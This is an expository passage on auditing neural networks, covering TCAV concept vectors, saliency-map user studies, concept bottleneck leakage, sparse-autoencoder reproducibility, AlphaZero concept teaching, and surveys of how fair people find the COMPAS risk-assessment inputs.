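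The networks' training labels did not include gender or race, but both concepts affected the output. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The effect of race grew stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas texture already affected the zebra score in earlier layers.

These trials used relative concept vectors, for which the auditor trains the linear classifier to distinguish pictures of a concept from pictures of related concepts instead of random ones. For "striped", for instance, the comparison pictures would be of dotted and meshed textures. This helps separate concepts that overlap, but the score then depends on which related concepts the auditor chose.

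The ping-pong result quantified something that *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) had described from examples. That paper reported that a model very often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls. The clothing may have contributed, and a score for race alone would not show how much. An auditor could test "red" separately, but race and clothing colour might be hard to separate if they usually occur together in the training pictures.

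The same work gives a reason to examine the trained model as well as its data. About 55 per cent of the training pictures for "basketball" included at least one white person, yet the pictures the model treated as most typical of the class showed Black people. The reasons were unclear.

Kim and colleagues also tested images designed to fool a network. They made one network classify essentially random noise as a zebra, and did the same with a picture of something else after changes too small to see. The pattern of TCAV scores for these false zebras differed from the pattern for real ones. An auditor who knew the usual pattern might treat a departure from it as a warning sign, though Kim and colleagues say this may not be enough to build a defence on.

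### An experiment with a known answer

A result that matches expectations, such as stripes mattering for "zebra", is weak evidence that a measurement works. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which they could roughly establish the right answer by other means. They wrote a caption in each of a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to classify them from the object, the word or both.

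They trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, a picture of a cab always had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30 per cent noise, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. More noise made the captions less useful for predicting the label.

To find out whether each network had learned to use the object or the caption, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant the network could rely on the object, and a large drop meant it had relied on the caption. They then made one concept vector from pictures of the object and another from captions whose surrounding pixels had been shuffled, and compared the TCAV scores with these accuracies.

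The TCAV scores closely matched the networks' accuracy on caption-free pictures. For cabs, the object mattered more than the caption by both measures at every noise level. For cucumbers, the result depended on the network, and both accuracy and the TCAV score for the object rose as the noise increased.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the score tracks what a network depends on. But the ground truth is only approximate, as the researchers say. A network that classifies cabs correctly without captions might still give the caption more weight when there is one. The researchers also knew in advance that there were only two candidates for what the network depended on, because they had added the captions themselves.

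### What people could read from saliency maps

The usual alternative to TCAV at the time was a saliency map, which gives each pixel in an image an importance value and displays the values as a heat map. Kim and colleagues tested whether people could use these maps to get the right answer in the caption experiment. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site, and used two of the four networks, the ones with 0 and 100 per cent noise.

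Each person completed six tasks about one network, covering the three classes and two types of saliency map. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps. They rated how important the object and the caption were to the model, each on a ten-point scale, and how confident they were on a five-point scale.

The maps correctly showed people which concept was more important only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either rated the two concepts about equally or rated the wrong one higher. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not.

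An auditor using these maps could therefore have confidently approved a network that relied on captions. The experiment compared people's reading of the maps with the TCAV scores themselves, and nobody was given TCAV scores to interpret. It is therefore evidence against using saliency maps for this purpose, but it doesn't show that people judge models better with TCAV.

### The retinopathy case

The trial closest to a real audit tested the model that grades diabetic retinopathy. The grades are 0 (no disease), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) and 4 (proliferative). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts.

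At level 4, the scores were high for signs doctors use at that level and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but it was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm (HMA) that is more common at level 2. This was the sign the eye doctor wanted the model to give less weight. Kim and colleagues considered its high score consistent with the model's error of grading mild cases as moderate.

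By the formula, a high level 1 score for HMA means that a step towards HMA raises the model's output for level 1, which alone would make the model more likely to answer "mild". HMA could explain the answer "moderate" only if it raised the level 2 output by more, and the TCAV score does not show which increase is larger. If HMA did not raise the level 2 output, reducing its effect on level 1 could make the overgrading worse.

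A later trial on a different model fits this literal reading. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, tested six signs with 20 sets of comparison pictures each. Microaneurysms ranked highest for level 1, in line with the diagnostic criteria. The highest-ranked sign for level 2 (moderate) was a blood-vessel abnormality that mainly belongs to level 3. The model graded several level 3 pictures as level 2, the error one would expect if a sign of severe disease raised the output for level 2. The researchers also found the abnormality in several training pictures labeled level 2, so the model may simply have learned the association from its training labels.

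The overgrading in the original case might also have had a cause unrelated to HMA. For the grading task, Kim and colleagues cite *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), though they do not say that they tested the same model. The system in that paper graded 74 of 125 mild cases as moderate and only 43 as mild. Krause and colleagues attribute its overgrading to thresholds they chose deliberately. The system checks the grades from the most severe downwards and assigns the first one whose probability passes a threshold. With a low threshold for "moderate", a picture can get that grade even when "mild" has a higher probability. Low thresholds make sense in screening, where a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

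If the same was true of the model Kim and colleagues tested, the doctor's request would have addressed the wrong part of the system. The developers could have reduced overgrading by raising a threshold, without changing how the model used any sign. A list of the model's decision factors would not include the threshold.

Even specialists find these signs hard to tell apart. When Krause and colleagues compared the majority grades of three ophthalmologists with a consensus of retina specialists, 30 of the 193 disagreements were about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. In a picture with no other signs, that distinction determines whether the grade is "mild" or "moderate". This difficulty also affects the concept test, because someone has to label the example pictures the auditor uses to make the vectors.

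The retinopathy trial covers the first three steps of the argument. The researchers measured a dependence, expressed it in a doctor's vocabulary and had a doctor judge it. For gender and race, they left step 3 to the reader. They did not carry out step 4 in either case. The paper suggests that TCAV may help experts fix model errors, but the researchers did not test whether reducing the weight of HMA improved the grades. They did not test step 5 either.

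### What the score leaves out

Multiplying every sensitivity in the zebra table by 100 would leave the TCAV score at 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that another measure could include the size of each sensitivity. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a positive value could mean that a prediction rises from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. In one of their tests, a network classified bars by orientation with perfect accuracy, yet two of its three layers had significant scores for colour, which was irrelevant to the task.

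Counting signs can also hide a large effect. If a concept strongly raises the output for half of the pictures and strongly lowers it for the other half, the score is 0.5, the same as for a concept that does nothing. A skin classifier like ModelDerm, whose response to dark pigment reversed on magnified images, could produce this result if the auditor mixed magnified and unmagnified images. Even with accurate effect sizes, an auditor would not know how much each factor should count, which was the difficulty with the two invented models for ranking patients.

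TCAV makes two assumptions about linearity. It represents a concept by a single direction, which requires a flat boundary between pictures that show the concept and pictures that do not. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the boundary is not always flat and proposes an extension for curved ones. The derivative also describes only the effect of a tiny step from a picture's current activations. Suppose an output equals the product of two activations, each standing for one concept. For a picture where both are zero, the derivative along each concept is zero, although raising both activations to 1 would raise the output to 1. An auditor who tested the concepts one at a time on such pictures would conclude that neither mattered.

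TCAV can test only for concepts that somebody has already thought of, and this limit also matters in practice. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, 2022) tested whether concept tests and two other kinds of explanation would reveal artificial signals that models had been trained to rely on. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the signal beforehand, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background.

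## Studies of how far concept measurements can be trusted

Kim and colleagues could compare TCAV scores with a known answer because they had added the captions to the pictures themselves. An auditor of a released model has no such answer, so trust in a concept measurement has to rest on studies of how these measurements go wrong.

### Present in the activations, absent from the decision

A probe can detect concepts that play no part in a model's output. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. These correspondences alone do not show that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

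Suppose a skin classifier has a layer with two activations. The first, *a*, rises with the darkness of the mole, and the second, *b*, rises with the pinkness of the light. The malignancy score is 2*a*. A probe can detect pink light by reading *b*, but changing *b* would not change the score.

TCAV's derivative is meant to detect when a concept has no effect on the model's score, and it is zero along the pure direction for pink light, (0, 1). But the linear classifier may not find the pure direction. If the example pictures of pink light also tend to show darker moles, the concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the model's score is (2, 0), so the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1 even though pink light has no effect.

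Ablation is a more direct check. Removing *b* from the invented classifier leaves the score unchanged, which is the right answer. But ablation can miss a concept that the output depends on. If two activations carry the same concept and the output depends on whichever is larger, removing one of them may change nothing. Ablation can also make an activation seem to matter when its variation across real pictures never affects the output. If an activation always lies between 5 and 7 for real pictures, and the network responds to it only when it falls below 1, setting it to zero would still change the output.

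Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons to distrust such deletion tests. First, it is unclear how to remove a concept completely without disturbing others, and setting it to zero, the usual method, does not guarantee this. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce, and a network can behave unpredictably on them. Averaging over realistic values is more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation and a good model of which values are realistic. They also note that people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

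An auditor can instead edit the input, as Cooke and colleagues did when they added diseases to chest X-rays. This avoids unrealistic activations if the edited image is realistic, but their editing tool sometimes also enlarged the heart. Ablations and edited inputs tend to fail for different reasons, so a result found with both is more convincing than one found with either alone.

### The choice of example pictures

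A concept measurement also depends on the pictures that define the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim (not Been Kim) and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of pictures matters by explaining the same network with two different sets. The network sorted photographs into 365 types of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. The two sets came from public collections of pictures with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

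The simplest of the three methods fitted a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the network's answers. With the ADE20k dataset, the leading concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With the Pascal dataset, they were "plaything" and "road", and dogs appeared important for corn fields. A second method, NetDissect, labels individual neurons by the concepts that activate them. Of the 123 neurons the researchers compared, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

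Ramaswamy and colleagues made two TCAV vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from the Pascal picture collection and one from ADE20k, and compared their directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was below 0.1, about what one would expect from unrelated directions. Yet each vector separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it fairly well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors disagree because the collections differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

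The low similarity means that the direction found for "dog" depends partly on the examples used. It does not prove that an auditor would reach a different conclusion, because two dissimilar vectors can still produce similar TCAV scores. The score depends only on how each vector lines up with the gradient. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, but acknowledge that few suitable collections exist. They tested each method on only one network. An auditor could at least repeat a test with a second collection and treat the question as open if the results disagree.

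### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the answer

Explaining the label "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network detects a toilet and uses it to classify the room as a bathroom. This is doubtful if toilets are harder for the network to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to detect concepts from a standard network's activations. They scored concepts and scenes with the same adjusted measure of precision, where a higher score means easier to recognise.

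Bathrooms scored 43.3 per cent, higher than any of the five concepts that mattered most in one method's explanation of "bathroom": toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). Across the whole dataset, the median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. In a second dataset, of birds, the medians were 2.3 per cent for concepts such as the colour of a body part and 65.9 per cent for species.

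A network could still combine a weak signal for "toilet" with many other weak signals, and recognise a bathroom better than any single object in it. Low learnability therefore does not rule out that the network uses a concept, but it does make it more likely that the network recognises bathrooms by something else and that toilets are merely common in them. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Their rule would exclude many of the concepts that people would most naturally choose.

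The researchers also recruited 125 people online to test how many concepts people can handle. Each participant in the concept groups looked at ten pictures and ticked which concepts were present from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The researchers then used the ticks to calculate which of four scenes the explanation pointed to, and checked whether it matched the model's answer.

| Concepts to check | Median time per picture | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Share of pictures where the explanation gave the model's answer |
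|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |

Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts. They predicted the model's answer correctly 60.0 per cent of the time and took only 11.6 seconds per picture. Guessing among the four options would be correct 25 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between people, so the small advantage for concepts may be due to chance. When asked how many concepts they preferred in an explanation, 82 per cent of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64.

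NetDissect uses 1,197 concepts, far more than anyone would check by hand. But an auditor who wants to know whether gender affects a decision needs to test only one concept, and software can do the measuring. The limit matters most for an auditor who wants a complete list of factors, which step 5 of the argument requires.

### Whether the explanation reproduces the output

An explanation might name sensible concepts and still misdescribe the computation. Kumar and Ahuja test for this by trying to recalculate the model's output from the explanation alone. They studied methods that find concepts automatically, without labelled examples. For each possible class, such a method lists a few concepts, how strongly each is present in the picture and how important each is. If the explanation is faithful, multiplying presence by importance and adding up the results should give the model's score for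 that class:

*ŷ*ᵢ = α₁*c*₁ + α₂*c*₂ + … + α*ₖcₖ*

Here *c* is the presence of each concept, α is its importance for class *i*, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the recalculated score. Kumar and Ahuja use a plain sum so that a person reading the explanation can follow it. If the recalculation needed another neural network, that network would need explaining too.

They measure the error partly by converting the scores to probabilities, adding up the absolute differences across all classes, and halving the total. The result ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst possible. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

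Faithfulness has no known correct value to compare this measure with, so researchers tested it on three explanations whose order of quality was certain. The best copied the weights of the network's own final layer. The next kept the same concepts but gave them random importances, and the worst had random concepts too. The measure ranked them correctly, with errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883. One older measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances, because it didn't take the importances into account. In one version of another older measure, the recalculated class matched the model's 9 per cent of the time with the best explanation and 98 per cent with the completely random one.

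Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on a network that classifies objects, with five concepts per class. The errors ranged from 0.195, for a sparse autoencoder, to 0.932. Agreement on the top class is a weak test of an explanation, since those from a method called CRAFT pointed to the same top class as the model for 90.6 per cent of pictures yet had an error of 0.878.

Much of the error arises because most of these methods find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class, so they do badly when the sum also has to produce that class's score for other pictures. These errors matter when the model decides between close alternatives, because the decision depends on both scores. In the retinopathy case, knowing how a sign affected the output for "mild" did not explain why the model answered "moderate". The errors are irrelevant for remote alternatives, such as "teapot"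 when somebody only wants to know why the model answered "zebra".

The benchmark covers only a network's final layer and does not include TCAV, which is not meant to reconstruct the output. Only two of the methods improved steadily with more concepts, and both levelled off.

### Models that must decide through named concepts

Developers can also try to build faithfulness into the model. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, state when a set of named concepts is enough to explain an output. Once somebody knows the concepts, no other detail of the input should give any further information about the output. In symbols, with *Y* for the output, *C* for the concepts and *X* for any other detail of the input,

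*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition also makes checking feasible. To compare a model's answers with a person's for every possible black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels, an auditor would need 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. If ten yes-or-no concepts are enough, the number falls to 1,024.

A concept bottleneck model is designed to meet this condition. Its first part learns from labelled examples to score the input on each of a fixed list of concepts. Its second part calculates the output from those scores alone. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly marked a mole's border as irregular can correct the score and see how the diagnosis changes.

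The scores can carry more than their names suggest, a problem that researchers call leakage. In an invented skin classifier, the second part calculates

malignancy = 50 × (border score − 0.85)

and answers "malignant" if the result is positive. A border score near 1 means "irregular". During training, the first part comes to give irregular borders a score of 0.89 in white light and 0.81 in pink light. The malignancy is then +2 in white light and −2 in pink light. An auditor who reads the concepts sees "irregular border" both times, but the lamp has decided the diagnosis.

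Training can encourage this because developers often train both parts together, minimising the task error plus a multiple of the concept error. Scores of 0.89 and 0.81 are both close to the correct value of 1, with squared errors of only about 0.01 and 0.04. If pink light helps to predict the training labels, letting it affect the score can reduce the task error by more than it increases the weighted concept error. The output still depends only on the concept scores, but the "irregular border" score may then reflect pink light as well as the border.

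Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents this. Both irregular borders would become 1, and the malignancy would be 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 under either lamp. A model could still pass on information through systematic errors in the concepts, such as marking borders in pink light as regular. An auditor could find such errors by comparing the concepts with a dermatologist's labels.

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) round their concepts for this reason. They also address the problem that even a concept that leaks nothing may not match its name. For example, "has stripes" might respond to a background texture. Their model cuts a picture into parts and matches each part to one of a limited set of small images, called prototypes. A table lists the concepts that belong to each prototype. "Brown hair" then means that a part looks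 like one of the "brown hair" prototypes, which a person can inspect.

One study tested whether people could repair a concept bottleneck model that uses prototypes, by training it on pictures of coloured digits with some wrong concept labels. Some prototypes came out wrong, such as a picture of one digit with the label of another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. The model's concepts were less accurate than an ordinary bottleneck's on photographs of celebrities' faces (78.5 against 81.3 per cent) and about equally accurate on birds.

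The protection against leakage comes from the rounding, which an ordinary bottleneck model could use too. The prototypes make a concept's meaning visible, but a neural network still computes which prototype a part resembles, and its measure of resemblance might differ from a person's. Adding prototypes made the model more accurate but gave people more to check. Neither design helps an auditor check a model that was already trained in the ordinary way.

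### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on ordinary trained models, and some researchers hoped they would reveal the features a model actually uses. If they do, two SAEs trained on the same model should find roughly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same text in the same order, differing only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if both vectors matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

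Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest partner in the second SAE responded to something unrelated.

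The overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds depends on how they are trained. Longer training increased it, and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older SAE design was also more consistent than the newer one that Paulo and Belrose mainly used. This may explain why earlier work was more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Comparisons within a published collection can also make SAEs look more consistent than they are, because the SAEs may share a seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same one.

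Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

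They also argue that unstable features can reflect something real. Several features together may cover the same small region of activation space in every run, though each run divides it differently. Suppose one SAE represents a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the whole space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. Under Paulo and Belrose's threshold, all of them would count as unshared.

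This suggests that an auditor test groups of related features and repeat the analysis with several seeds. Rare factors are more of a concern, because a feature that seldom activates will have little effect on average but might decide the few cases that an audit exists to find. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that activated least often were the ones that did not appear with other seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

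An auditor who can name the concept may not need an SAE. A simple probe learns the concept directly from labelled examples, while an SAE only approximates the activations and can lose part of the signal. The probe's result still depends on the choice of examples. An SAE is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, which is when Adebayo and colleagues found concept tests ineffective. Even then, it helps only if the unknown factor is among the features found in that particular training run.

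### Concepts that people lack

All these methods end with a person naming a concept, but the concept may not have a name. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Kim (2023) compared the concepts that machines represent with those that humans have. The two sets overlap, but machines represent some concepts that humans lack. As a human analogy, she gave the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and loving that grows only with time. She said she would have to teach a listener a good deal about Korean culture to explain it properly.

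Her example from AI was move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players can partly make sense of the move in retrospect but cannot generalise from it. She expected harmful surprises to come from the same region, the part of *M* outside *H*. She also criticised her field, including some of her own methods, for acting as if that region did not exist.

A missing concept can also distort what an auditor concludes about the familiar ones. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derive this for a simple statistical model. With one known concept and one unknown concept, and the known concept scaled to a variance of 1, their result reduces to

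apparent weight = *w*ₖ + *b* × *w*ᵤ

where *w*ₖ and *w*ᵤ are the true weights of the known and unknown concepts, and *b* is the covariance between the two. If both true weights are 1 and *b* is −0.5, the known concept appears to have a weight of only 0.5. If *b* is +0.5, it appears to have a weight of 1.5. An auditor who had never thought of the second concept would misjudge the first.

Parisini and colleagues propose a way to detect that a concept is missing. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, one distance falls as the other rises. Going underground brings the traveller closer to both poles at once, which cannot be explained without the concept of depth. They call such a hidden concept "frustrating". Two known concepts and a third direction in the activations are frustrated when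 the relation between the two known concepts has the opposite sign to the product of their relations with the third. In this example, the two distances are negatively related to each other, but each is also negatively related to depth, so the product of their relations with depth is positive and the signs conflict.

In tests on 600 simulated datasets, conflict between a hidden concept and the known ones, called frustration, lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models that lacked the hidden concept. An unrestricted network did equally well whether the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them. A measure that gave more weight to directions affecting the output reliably revealed the conflict, but ordinary angles between directions did not.

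They then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. For sarcasm, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment. Adding the hidden concept reduced the frustration score in both tasks, with *p* = 0.0488 each time. This is weak support because the value is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten training runs on overlapping data. The researchers also chose the missing concept themselves. An auditor who saw a high frustration score would know that a concept might be missing but would still have to work out which one.

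### Teaching people new concepts

Kim proposes addressing the gap by having people learn some of the machine's concepts. Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that were consistently more present along the line it preferred than along a line it rejected. For each candidate they found the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfied

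*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations on the preferred and rejected lines. They then discarded most of the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether this version improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To favour new ideas, they dropped another 27.1 per cent of the remainder, keeping those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

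Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without any names or explanations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
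| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Their performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural bishop move, while AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the black king. That weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, usually counted as six together.

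Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. All four players received the teaching, so there was no comparison group. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's play may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The researchers consider this less likely for players who already search for such moves routinely.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, an audit would require more than that. They learned to choose moves as AlphaZero would, without anyone having to define the concepts exactly. The researchers described the concepts but warned that their descriptions might not capture them fully. Chess also has an undisputed objective, and a stronger player was available to check the grandmasters' answers. An auditor who found an unfamiliar concept in a lending model would have to describe it well enough for other people to decide whether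 it was an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

After Kim's talk, an audience member pointed out that however many of the machine's concepts people learned, some of the rest might matter for safety. Kim agreed that *M* and *H* would never be equal, and said some of the machine's concepts might be impossible for people to understand. She thought researchers should choose a particular problem, such as language models' false statements, and learn the concepts relevant to it.

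## Studies of people as judges of decision factors

Step 3 of the argument is that people can judge which of a model's decision factors are legitimate. They cannot do this for a concept they do not understand. They also disagree about factors they do understand, such as a defendant's school grades, and they can overlook a factor that an explanation was supposed to reveal.

### Where a standard of legitimacy can come from

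Discrimination law gives the firmest standard, because it forbids using some attributes, such as race, in many decisions. But it leaves most other factors open. For example, it does not settle whether a diagnostic program should respond to a blue-white veil over a mole.

Professionals can settle many such questions from what they know about their field, though the relevance of brown spots around a mole remained debatable in DeGrave and colleagues' audit of skin classifiers. Professional knowledge also shows only whether a factor is evidence for a conclusion, and people may still object that using it is unfair.

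Public judgement is a third possible standard, and it can conflict with the other two. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire asks defendants how many of their friends have been arrested, whether they often feel left out, and what grades they got in high school. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) point out that anti-discrimination law does not restrict such inputs, because none of them directly records race or gender. Yet most of the people they surveyed called these inputs unfair.

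An auditor who followed the law's list of protected attributes would accept friends' arrests as a factor, even though public opinion is against it. Using the factor may still be unlawful, because under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful for its effects on a protected group even if it never uses group membership.

### Which factors people call fair

In September and October 2017, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans, telling them that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail before trial. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire.

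Of the participants, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The other 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the American population in gender, education and politics. The table gives the results for the Mechanical Turk group. The remaining participants gave a neutral rating.

| Information about the defendant | Called it unfair | Called it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 95% |
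| Own criminal history | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 29% | 62% |
| Personality | 44% | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 51% | 40% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 64% | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 70% | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 21% |

Participants came close to full agreement on only two of the ten factors. A majority called five of the ten unfair, but for attitudes to crime (for example, whether a hungry person has a right to steal) that majority was 51 per cent. With 196 people, sampling error alone is about plus or minus seven percentage points, so this result does not show which side most people would take. The larger panel ranked the factors similarly, but its members agreed with each other less and were more likely to call a factor fair.

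An auditor could take the majority view on each factor, but would then call school grades illegitimate even though a fifth of participants thought it fair to use them. A vote also does not show why participants disagreed, which matters because an auditor might treat a dispute about facts differently from one about values.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed that people judge a factor by eight of its properties:

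- whether the court can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether the person can change it by choice
- whether it can cause the outcome, here a breach of bail
- whether its use can cause a vicious cycle
- whether its use can harm groups that the law protects
- whether membership of such a group can cause it

The vicious cycle is easiest to see with friends' criminal records. If courts are harsher on people whose friends have records, more people will end up with records, and their own friends will then look riskier too. This objection concerns the effect of many courts using the factor, which examining a single decision would not reveal.

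In a preliminary survey, people gave relevance as a reason in 74 per cent of their responses. In the main survey, people rated each factor on the eight properties and on fairness. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to use a person's property ratings to predict whether they would call a factor fair. Its predictions were correct 88 per cent of the time for the Mechanical Turk group and 87 per cent for the panel.

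Relevance had by far the largest effect. Each extra point on the seven-point relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgement by 2.47, which would raise a 50 per cent probability of "fair" to about 71 per cent. The two properties about protected groups had no significant effect.

One model predicted most people's judgements well, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason similarly from a factor's properties to its fairness. Most disagreement arose earlier, when people assessed the properties. They disagreed most about causes, such as whether a factor can lead someone to breach bail. Agreement about whether group membership causes a factor was below 0.2 for all ten factors, on a scale from 0 (ratings spread evenly over all seven options) to 1 (everyone gives the same rating).

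If this is right, it helps the case for step 3, because researchers can study whether poor school grades make people more likely to breach bail. Better evidence might then settle some disputes that look moral. But calling a factor "relevant" is already close to giving a verdict on its use. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason, and the statistical model would then be predicting one form of the verdict from another.

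The researchers partly checked for this by asking a separate group about the properties but not about fairness. This group's ratings were very similar, so the fairness question did not distort the answers much. But people can form an opinion about fairness without being asked, so the problem may remain. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also expect the shared reasoning to depend on culture.

Later surveys have done little to test that expectation. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people find algorithmic decisions. Twenty-three of the studies took place in the United States, and only one each in South Korea and China. Criminal justice was the most common subject, with eleven studies. All participants in the 2026 survey by Keswani and colleagues were American.

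### A factor that stands in for another

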